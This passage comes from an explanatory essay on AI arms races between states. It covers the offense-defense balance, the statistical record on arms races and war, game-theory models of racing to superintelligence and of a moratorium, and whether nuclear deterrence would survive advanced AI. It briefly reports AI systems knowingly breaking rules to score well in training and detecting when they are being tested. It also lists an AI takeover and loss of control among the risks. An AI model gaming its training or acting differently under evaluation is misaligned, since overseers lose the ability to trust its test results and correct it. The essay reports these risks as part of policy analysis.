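It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping states or small groups invent new biological weapons, and others who think countermeasures would work. They add that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack, which Jervis thought had happened in 1914.

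Some scholars doubt that there is a meaningful balance to measure. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a related dispute among realists. Defensive realists think a state might infer a rival's intentions from the forces it chooses, while offensive realists think it can't because aggressors have reasons to mislead. AI supports the offensive realists' argument because it has such general uses that an aggressor's choices would look much like any other state's.

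Jervis concluded that if states of roughly equal size could not conquer each other, anarchy, meaning the lack of a government above them, would be "relatively unimportant". If AI gave defenders a large enough advantage, most of the reason for pooling armies would therefore disappear.

### How the balance can shift as investment grows

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that whether a technology favors attack or defense can depend on how much both sides have invested. In many contests, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. For example, two small armies can't cover a long border without leaving gaps. As both grow, the attacker first gains enough troops to push through a gap, and later the defender gains enough to close the gaps.

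They saw the same pattern in the search for software flaws. As a simple illustration, suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

If each side finds 1 per cent of the flaws, the attacker succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 61 per cent when each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, and to 94 per cent when each finds 50 per cent. It then falls to 61 per cent when each finds 90 per cent, and to about 10 per cent when each finds 99 per cent. Better AI for both sides would make break-ins easier at first and much harder later.

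Real defenders are slower than this one because they must install repairs on millions of machines, and new software brings new flaws. There may be no quick repair for a new pathogen. But if Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, an advantage for attackers in the early years of AI would be weak evidence that attackers will keep it.

### When arming is the sensible choice

While the balance is unknown, a government still has to decide whether to arm. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that arming is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake, depending on a state's power, Jervis's two variables and what the state knows about its rival's motives. Arming protects against an aggressor, but it can also frighten a harmless rival into arming and convince it that the first state is the aggressor.

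In an invented example, a state loses 100 points if an aggressor catches it unprepared. Arming takes 5 points and prevents that loss, but arming against a harmless rival provokes a reaction that loses the state another 20. Arming is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival is an aggressor exceeds 21 per cent. If the state would instead lose 1,000 points by being caught unprepared, the threshold falls to about 2.5 per cent. A government that believes in a decisive strategic advantage could therefore sensibly arm against a rival that is very probably harmless. But the same belief would frighten the rival too, and a more damaging reaction would push the threshold back up. Adding the chance that a hurried state loses control of its own AI changes the calculation again ("Whether states gain by racing to superintelligence").

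Glaser counted Germany's naval build-up before the First World War among the mistakes. The British reaction was predictable. Jervis quotes Grey telling the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

### Armed peace at a price

An arms race costs money even if it doesn't end in war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can save money by limiting their arms, but they cannot safely cut so far that one of them would gain by attacking. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint".

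Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, give a simplified version in which the trade-off is easy to see. Each of two identical states has resources of 1 a year and spends a share *z* on arms. They split some disputed issues worth *v*. The winner of a war gets all of *v* and the loser's territory, worth *u* a year, never needs to arm again, and pays a yearly cost *c*. The loser gets nothing from then on. If each state values next year at a fraction *d* of this year, and an attacker wins with probability *p*, their payoffs imply that peace is at least as good as attacking when

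*d*(1 − *z*) + *v*/2 ≥ *p*[*v* − *c* + *d*(1 + *u*)].

With *d* = 0.9, *v* = 0.2, *u* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, if both states spend 10 per cent of their resources on arms, a state gains by attacking only when its chance of victory is above 63 per cent. If both spend 30 per cent, the threshold falls to just over 50 per cent. Heavy arms spending makes peace worth less, so each side is more tempted to end the rivalry by force.

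Fearon identified a feedback that is wasteful in its own right. When a state arms to deter its rival, it finds the status quo less attractive, which gives the rival a reason to arm more. In the security dilemma, much of the trouble comes from states not knowing whether their rivals are hostile, and openness could help with that. But in Fearon's account, the costs can arise even when states judge each other correctly. Even complete openness about secret AI programmes would therefore not be enough to end the competition.

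His model also shows that a costly peace can last as long as arms keep attack unattractive. On this account, states can keep separate armies, though doing so is expensive.

Bressler and colleagues find that states do best when defence is very strong. As attack becomes easier, states must spend more to keep the peace, until war breaks out. Beyond that point, making attack even easier can leave them better off, because wars become shorter and more decisive. States are worst off in the middle, where spending is heavy and wars are long. Japan went through more than a century of war between rival lords before three successive commanders, using new weapons and organisation, conquered enough land to unite it. In China, Qin Shi Huang ended the Warring States period with a nine-year campaign. Each conquest ended anarchy inside the country, along with the military spending and fighting it had caused.

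This version of the argument against separate armies relies on conquest, and it implies that the average state might gain from war. But that average is calculated before anyone knows who will win, and the loser in the model is eliminated. Nuclear retaliation could also cause losses far larger than any prize. Bressler and colleagues rank federation above conquest. They also warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of slaughter, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

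### The statistical record

In theory, an arms race can end in war or in an expensive peace. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had missed some.

In 1979, Michael Wallace published the first striking evidence linking arms races to war. He calculated how fast military spending had been growing on both sides before 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

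Critics objected to the way he had built his index and chosen his cases. He had also split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so that one enormous war counted many times over. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such pairs and used a simpler test of whether both sides had been building up quickly in the three years before the dispute. The relationship nearly vanished:

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
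|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Diehl's sample is too small to show that arms races are harmless. It has only twelve races, and if one more had ended in war, the share that did so would have risen from 25 to 33 per cent. But ten of his thirteen wars had no arms race before them, so a race is not necessary for war.

Susan Sample's work from the late 1990s onwards restored support for part of Wallace's finding. She allowed more time for war to follow a dispute, and found that some disputes that had ended peacefully during an arms race led to war between the same states within five years. In her results, mutual build-ups made escalation more likely before 1945, but the link weakened or disappeared in the nuclear age.

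Later researchers turned to rivals, meaning pairs of states with a long history of hostility. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison reported in 2005 that arms races between rivals made both disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found in 2011 that races occurred mostly within rivalries and were linked to war mainly after a rivalry had lasted for some time. Researchers now broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the races cause the wars.

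A correlation between arms races and war does not show that arming causes war, because hostility can produce both. In a hypothetical set of 100 hostile and 100 friendly pairs of states, 80 of the hostile pairs and 10 of the friendly pairs arm. War breaks out in 20 per cent of the hostile pairs and 1 per cent of the friendly pairs, and these rates are the same for pairs that arm and pairs that don't. About 18 per cent of the arming pairs then fight, against about 4 per cent of the others, even though arming has no effect. Governments may also arm because they already expect a war. Glaser made the related point that if a dangerous situation made arming rational, the situation may have caused the war that followed, and disarming might have brought it sooner.

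The bias can also make arms races look more dangerous than they are, because a study that begins with disputes leaves out any race that deterred a dispute from starting. The record gives modest support to the premise that races end in catastrophe, but none to the idea that they must.

### Whether competition in AI is an arms race

All of these studies measured armies. AI is also used to write software, read medical scans and answer customers' questions, and many scholars think this makes the comparison misleading. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. Many prefer "technology race", but they accept that such a race could include an arms race in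 military AI.

AI competition differs from a pure arms race, in which each side's gain in security is largely the other's loss, because two countries can both gain from advances such as better medical software. Companies would also keep investing to win customers even if the rival state gave up. Hatz cites work on the space race, in which prestige drove much of the competition. A government seeking prestige or profit needs different inducements to slow down than one that fears invasion. Calling the contest an arms race may help to start one by persuading officials that the other side is already arming.

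The opposing argument depends more on effects than on purposes. A government that cannot tell a rival's commercial data centres from the beginnings of a weapons programme may respond to both. If the systems inside could be turned to cyberattack or weapons design within days, their civilian label would do little to reassure it. In an arms race, in the usual sense, each side arms because the other does. A commercial boom can become one without any new construction, once governments start to treat it as a source of military power. The evidence on whether the United States and China have reached that point is in "How the United States and China have behaved so far".

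The choice of term also affects whether anyone would notice a race. Wallace and Diehl detected arms races from military budgets. Companies do much of the work on AI and pay for it as civilian investment, so the same method could miss an AI race for years.

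## Whether states gain by racing to superintelligence

In a race to superintelligence, unlike an ordinary arms race, each state has reason to fear its own weapons as well as its rivals', because a state that hurries might build a system it can't control. If that system ruined everyone, the state would gain nothing by coming first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large the danger must be before a state does better by holding back.

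### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment from the 1950s. In the version in RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the police have caught two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Suppose each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both talk, but if only one talks, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and serve five years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

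People who think a race to superintelligence is unavoidable often see it as a prisoner's dilemma. A 2026 online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who holds that "there is no pause button" because the winner takes everything and the loser cannot retaliate. On this view, both powers might prefer that everyone stopped, but each would still rather race, whatever the other does.

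In the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, like the hunters in Rousseau's story. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does. In both, no player could do better by changing course alone.

The case for states giving up separate armies depends partly on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each state gains by breaking an agreement to stop racing, so the agreement needs an authority that can punish cheats. No such authority exists under anarchy, which would be a reason to create one. In a stag hunt, states can stop racing and keep their armies, provided each is confident enough that the others have stopped ("Whether states could agree on limits and verify them"). Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each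 can punish a betrayal in the next round, but the loser of a race to superintelligence might have no later chance to punish the winner.

### A worked game

Suppose two evenly matched states each decide whether to race or hold back. If one wins, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 60. If there is a catastrophe, such as loss of control over the AI, each state loses 200. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs and risks are illustrative.

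Let *r*₁ be the chance of catastrophe if one state races and *r*₂ the chance if both do. The average payoffs are

racing alone = 100(1 − *r*₁) − 200*r*₁

being raced against = −200*r*₁

both racing = 50(1 − *r*₂) − 200*r*₂.

Three pairs of risks give three different games:

| Risk if one races / if both do | Racing alone | Being raced against | Both racing | Both holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
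| 5% / 10% | 85 | −10 | 25 | 60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% / 20% | 55 | −30 | 0 | 60 | Stag hunt |
| 15% / 40% | 55 | −30 | −50 | 60 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

At the lowest risks, a state gains by racing whether its rival holds back (85 instead of 60) or races (25 instead of −10). Both therefore race and get 25 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. If the risk is 15 per cent when one state races and 20 per cent when both do, racing alone is worth slightly less than mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does the same. If it expects the rival to race, it races too, because 0 is better than −30. If the risk when both race is 40 per cent instead, a state should hold back even when it expects its rival to race, because the chance of victory would not make up for the added risk.

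With these payoffs, racing alone beats mutual restraint only if *r*₁ is below about 13 per cent. Haste mainly raises *r*₂, so the common argument that rivals in a race will hurry and skimp on safety is a weaker case for restraint than it seems. A state whose rival is holding back can take its time, and if it could get *r*₁ down to 5 per cent, racing alone would stay tempting however dangerous a two-sided race was. If *r*₁ were 5 per cent and *r*₂ were 40 per cent, the states would be playing chicken, a game in which each wants to race if the other will give way, and so tries to convince the other that it never will.

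Even in the stag hunt, a state needs to be very confident that its rival will hold back. At 15 and 20 per cent, a state that holds back gains 5 points if its rival also holds back and loses 30 if its rival races. Holding back is therefore the better bet only if the state is at least 86 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. If defeat were worth −100 instead of 0, it would have to be 94 per cent sure.

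The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts the risks at 5 and 10 per cent, it will race whatever the other does. If the other puts them at 15 and 20 per cent but knows this, it will race too, even though it expects both to end up with 0 instead of 60.

### How careful rivals choose to be

In the worked game the risks are fixed, but real developers can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of this choice. Each team has a level of skill and takes some share *s* of the possible safety precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. In a disaster everyone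 gets 0.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by *d*. The second team can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *d*. It gains by doing so if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its precautions are no higher than

*s* = *d*/*e*,

or can take every precaution if *d* is at least as large as *e*. Between bitter enemies, with *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can take only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 60 per cent.

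More teams can make matters worse because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. If teams' skills are spread evenly at random over some range, the average gap between the best two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. Two teams that know they are equally skilled will cut their precautions to almost nothing, while teams without this knowledge can't be sure that cutting precautions would change who wins.

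The main weakness of this model is its assumption that a disaster is no worse for a team than the victory of a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues object in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that the loss of civilisation could far outweigh any strategic gain. The model also assumes that everyone is racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that it leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest.

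Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the role of information in a 2024 article on international technology races. Abraham and colleagues cite it among work on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation, and Roussel and colleagues cite it for the finding that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level. The formula *s* = *d*/*e* suggests that openness could help when it shows that the leader is far ahead, because the leader can then be careful, but hurt when it shows that the rivals are level, because both are then under pressure to hurry. A government deciding whether to disclose its progress may not know which effect disclosure would have, since it may not know how far its rival has got.

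### Whether to race at all

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two identical countries that simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and the other gets a smaller benefit from adopting it later. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The worked game divides into much the same two cases.

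The model's simplifications limit what its result can show about a ban. It assumes that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, so neither can decline to, and that both always hold the same view of the benefits and risks. It also assumes that governments can set the pace of the companies that do the work. A later RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, which could create conditions for cooperation.

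*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler rule. Let restraint be worth 0, victory *W* and catastrophe −*D*, with the same risk whether one side races or both do. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the risk must be above 50 per cent. This threshold falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not change the threshold, but it does affect how sure each side must be of the other. In the worked game, the required confidence rose from 86 to 94 per cent. The essay leaves that problem to verification.

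Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence make it self-defeating. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, a rival that expects to be at the owner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished. An AI that could defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it, and a lead that large probably requires very fast improvement, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system is controlled, the few people who control it could take over their own country. A state that raced alone would also face most of these dangers, so they raise *r*₁, whereas the danger of haste mostly does not.

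Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma if there is a "non-negligible probability" of such outcomes. This does not follow, because a risk of 5 per cent is not negligible and still produces a prisoner's dilemma in the worked game. In an example they give, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. A government that cares only about national survival will then build it.

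They also argue that verification need not be perfect because avoiding a race matters so much. In their sample payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, on the reading that fits their text. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 11 per cent, compared with 86 per cent in the worked game. Both games are stag hunts, so the amount of trust states need can vary widely from one stag hunt to another.

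### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues model a choice between racing and a moratorium. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses is completely safe but slower. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe.

Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both states behave alike. When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck plays only a small part in who wins, the formulas imply that a state will pause if its rival pauses and *C* is at least about 5.2*L* − 1. It will pause even if its rival races when *C* is at least about 19.7*L* − 1.

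For two equal states, *L* is a half. Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless of what the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a win, the first threshold falls to 0.8. More uncertainty about who would win also lowers that threshold, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

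Suppose one state in the model is ahead and would win nine times out of ten if both behaved alike. The leader will pause whatever its rival does once *C* reaches about 1, since it can be careful and still expect to win. The state behind will not pause until *C* reaches about 3.7, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

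In these formulas, two states that both "pause" still compete, and one of them still wins, but safely. The model therefore compares careful and hasty development more than it tests a ban, under which nobody would get the prize. It also covers only one decision and ends when the first state succeeds, although the loser could go on to build an unsafe system of its own.

The 15 per cent risk is an estimate based on surveys. In one of them, between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

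### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it complete military dominance, and he fears that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. But he also presents racing as a way to make AI safer. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he writes. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous system and still be in front, which is impossible with a lead of two months. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to bargain for an international safety regime, which he thinks other states would join because they could no longer hope to win.

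This plan's main appeal when trust is scarce is that it does not depend on trusting China. The models also partly support it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the precautions a leader can take without falling behind increase in proportion to its lead, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader is the first to pause.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects other arguments for racing and replies to them. AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and slowing AI down would delay these benefits. It might also slow safety research, because researchers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and could eventually use such systems as research assistants.

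Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that speed takes away the time researchers need for that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Also, many safety methods are tests for dangerous behaviour, and a failed test helps only if someone is then willing to stop. A country with a long lead could stop, as Aschenbrenner says, but a government in a close race would be under pressure to continue.

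They also doubt that a lead would be large enough, or last long enough, for one country to overpower its rivals. A thirtieth-generation system might overpower a country that had only the fifteenth generation, but not one that had the twenty-ninth. A rival that is falling behind can race harder, or it can steal or sabotage the leader's work ("What advanced AI does to espionage and secrecy" and "Preventive war and sabotage against a rival's AI programme"). Such a rival has its best chance to catch up when the leader slows down to work on safety, so the lead may run out sooner than the leader planned.

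Nor would technical safety remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five that could each bring catastrophe:

- An AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Someone misuses an AI that obeys.
- A rival starts a preventive war.
- A series of smaller disruptions adds up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand over control to AI systems because competition rewards it.

Making AI do what its owners intend would prevent only the takeover. If the five risks were independent and each had a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent, just above the level at which a state no longer gains by racing alone in the worked game.

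Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how arguments against racing could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They start by giving a state a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race to 1, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Their doubts about a decisive lead then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would make AI safer. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but mutual restraint ranks above racing alone only because of this last step, which depends on whether rivals can cooperate or deter each other.

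They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to. That effect is plausible if the rival mainly wants security. But a rival that strictly prefers racing, as in the first row of the worked game, would welcome the restraint and reach superintelligence first.

### Three dangers for the country that races

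Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers a race would pose to the United States, the simplest being that the United States might lose. At most one country can come first, and treating AI as a race could push China to try harder than it otherwise would.

Another danger is war. Militaries in a hurry may automate more decisions, possibly including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues think such systems could appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. A government might also attack while it still had a chance because it feared what its rival was about to build.

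They consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three. A race would shorten the time for safety research, draw people and money away from it and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Secrecy would limit public debate about the risks. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can build something dangerous, the least cautious may decide for everyone whether it gets built. Some current AI systems have already knowingly broken rules to score well in training, and the most advanced can often tell when they are being tested, which makes it harder to trust a good result.

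Rendall and colleagues also question whether Aschenbrenner's plan would work. The plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. A monopoly that protected Americans from a foreign dictator could also help a dictator at home. The government holding the lead would also have to want to use it to improve safety. In their view, the Trump administration, which has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. This objection applies even if Aschenbrenner is right about the value of a lead, because a government with time to be careful might still choose not to be.

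The safety research they favour includes work that one country does alone and then shares with others. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of an AI, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing this.

The worked game suggests that safety research makes a race less deadly but also more tempting, so it works best alongside some agreement on restraint. If better safety methods cut the risks from 15 and 20 per cent to 5 and 10, two states that are already racing gain 25 points each. But two states that had held back now have a reason to race, and if they do, each falls from 60 points to 25.

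Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, rather than choose between winning and slowing down. For instance, it could develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. If this worked, a state would have less to fear from coming second and would need less confidence in its rival before holding back.

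### What leaders believe about the prize and the risk

All of these results depend on assumed numbers. The models can show what a government should do if it values victory at 100 and catastrophe at −200, but not whether any president or party secretary holds those values.

Public statements by political and company leaders offer some clues to how they see the prize and the risk. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he believes the prize is very large. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". China's leader, Xi Jinping, has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though the essay describes the remark as hard to interpret. Company heads do not decide national policy, and in these remarks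 no one says how bad a catastrophe would be compared with defeat.

People have differed sharply over whether defeat is as bad as catastrophe. During the Second World War, some physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Some Americans in the Cold War took the opposite view, with the slogan "Better dead than Red". In the worked game, a government that thought defeat as bad as catastrophe, at −200, would race if its rival raced, unless disaster were certain. A government that agreed with Compton would refuse to race even at quite a low risk of catastrophe, whether or not its rival raced.

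Leaders may also have personal stakes in the decision. A reader of the essay pointed out that an ageing leader might accept a risk that makes no sense for the country because he hopes superintelligence will extend his life. Roussel and colleagues note that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, which can favour quick results over long-term safety.

Roussel and colleagues believe that leaders are becoming more aware of the risk. They cite scientists' warnings, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and signing a declaration is much easier for a government than giving up a lead. Public statements are also hard to interpret, because a government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger,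 whatever it plans to do itself. In a stag hunt, two leaders could each be privately convinced that racing is too dangerous and still race, because neither believes that the other is convinced.

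## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI

In the worked game, the winner of a race to superintelligence got 100 and the loser got 0. Those payoffs apply only if the winner could do as it liked with the loser. A loser that could still destroy the winner's cities might refuse its demands and keep its own army. The argument that separate armies cannot last therefore depends on whether a state behind in AI could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

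North Korea shows how much that ability matters. James Fearon uses the example in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but cannot safely invade it, and has failed to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares past conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches, which size, strength and skill decide. He says conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a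 higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about what is at stake.

This protection has limits. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it does. Other states would have to rely on a nuclear-armed ally or on the winner's restraint. A nuclear threat is also more believable from a government about to lose its capital than from one about to lose a remote island. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, in some cases even from a nuclear power. A state with superintelligence might go further by taking many small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war to resist.

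Under mutual assured destruction, each side has a second-strike capability, meaning it could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and mutual assured destruction, told 80,000 Hours that if this condition lasts, they expect fear of nuclear reprisal to keep limiting what any state can impose on its major nuclear-armed rivals. If AI ends it, they said, one state could have an unrivalled ability to threaten, coerce and dominate the others. They argue that a government needs to know which outcome to expect before it can judge how much an AI race matters.

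### The case that a first strike could work

In 2006, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending because counterforce strikes, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons, were becoming more practical. They argue that nuclear weapons survive by being hard to destroy or hard to find, but that more accurate missiles make concrete silos less protective and better sensors make weapons harder to hide. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they renewed the warning in 2023, adding that new conventional wars had raised the danger of states using nuclear escalation to coerce their enemies.

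AI could add most to the sensors, because it can sort through more data than any human staff. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Such a strike could begin and end a war between great powers within hours, leaving the defender at the mercy of the attacker's remaining weapons. Aschenbrenner's version is more futuristic. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib report in Lawfare that he expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They conclude that if he is right, the first nuclear power to get AGI would soon be the only nuclear power.

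An attacker can try to destroy the weapons before launch, shoot them down afterwards, or stop the order to fire from getting through. It can also combine these methods. A first strike that missed a few missiles might be enough if a missile defence could stop those.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. AI might pick out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea, or combine weak signals from many instruments into one picture (sensor fusion). On land, it might follow missile-carrying trucks from one satellite photograph to the next. But an attacker would also need weapons close enough to hit each submarine or truck before it moves, and would have to hit them all at nearly the same time, because the first explosion would warn the crews of the rest.

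Defenders can use AI too. Edward Geist of RAND, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) is the most detailed study of the question, stresses deception. If a state hides ten launchers among ninety convincing decoys, an attacker that cannot tell them apart must destroy all hundred. Geist also argues, in Fearon's account, that fusing the data for a completely successful strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum computer. But computer science results about such problems usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker could make do with a good approximation for the case it faced. The approximation would still have to be extremely good, because one overlooked submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

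Fearon adds other ways to keep nuclear forces hidden or out of reach, such as keeping bombers in the air. His colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. A commander can also choose a route by tossing a coin, and an attacker would lack the information needed to predict the result, however intelligent it is.

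Industrial capacity also limits the attacker, since factories would have to make thousands of new underwater sensors and ships would have to put them in place. Rivals may notice this work in time to respond, which gives the attacker good reason to keep its progress secret. Poorer nuclear states may struggle to pay for new submarines and decoys even when they see the need.

### Ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has probability *q* of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is *q*¹⁰. If *q* is 0.9, that chance is about 35 per cent, so the attack will probably fail to prevent retaliation. If *q* is 0.99, it rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves roughly one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives to fire back.

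The size of the fleet makes a large difference:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | One at sea | Four at sea | Ten at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |

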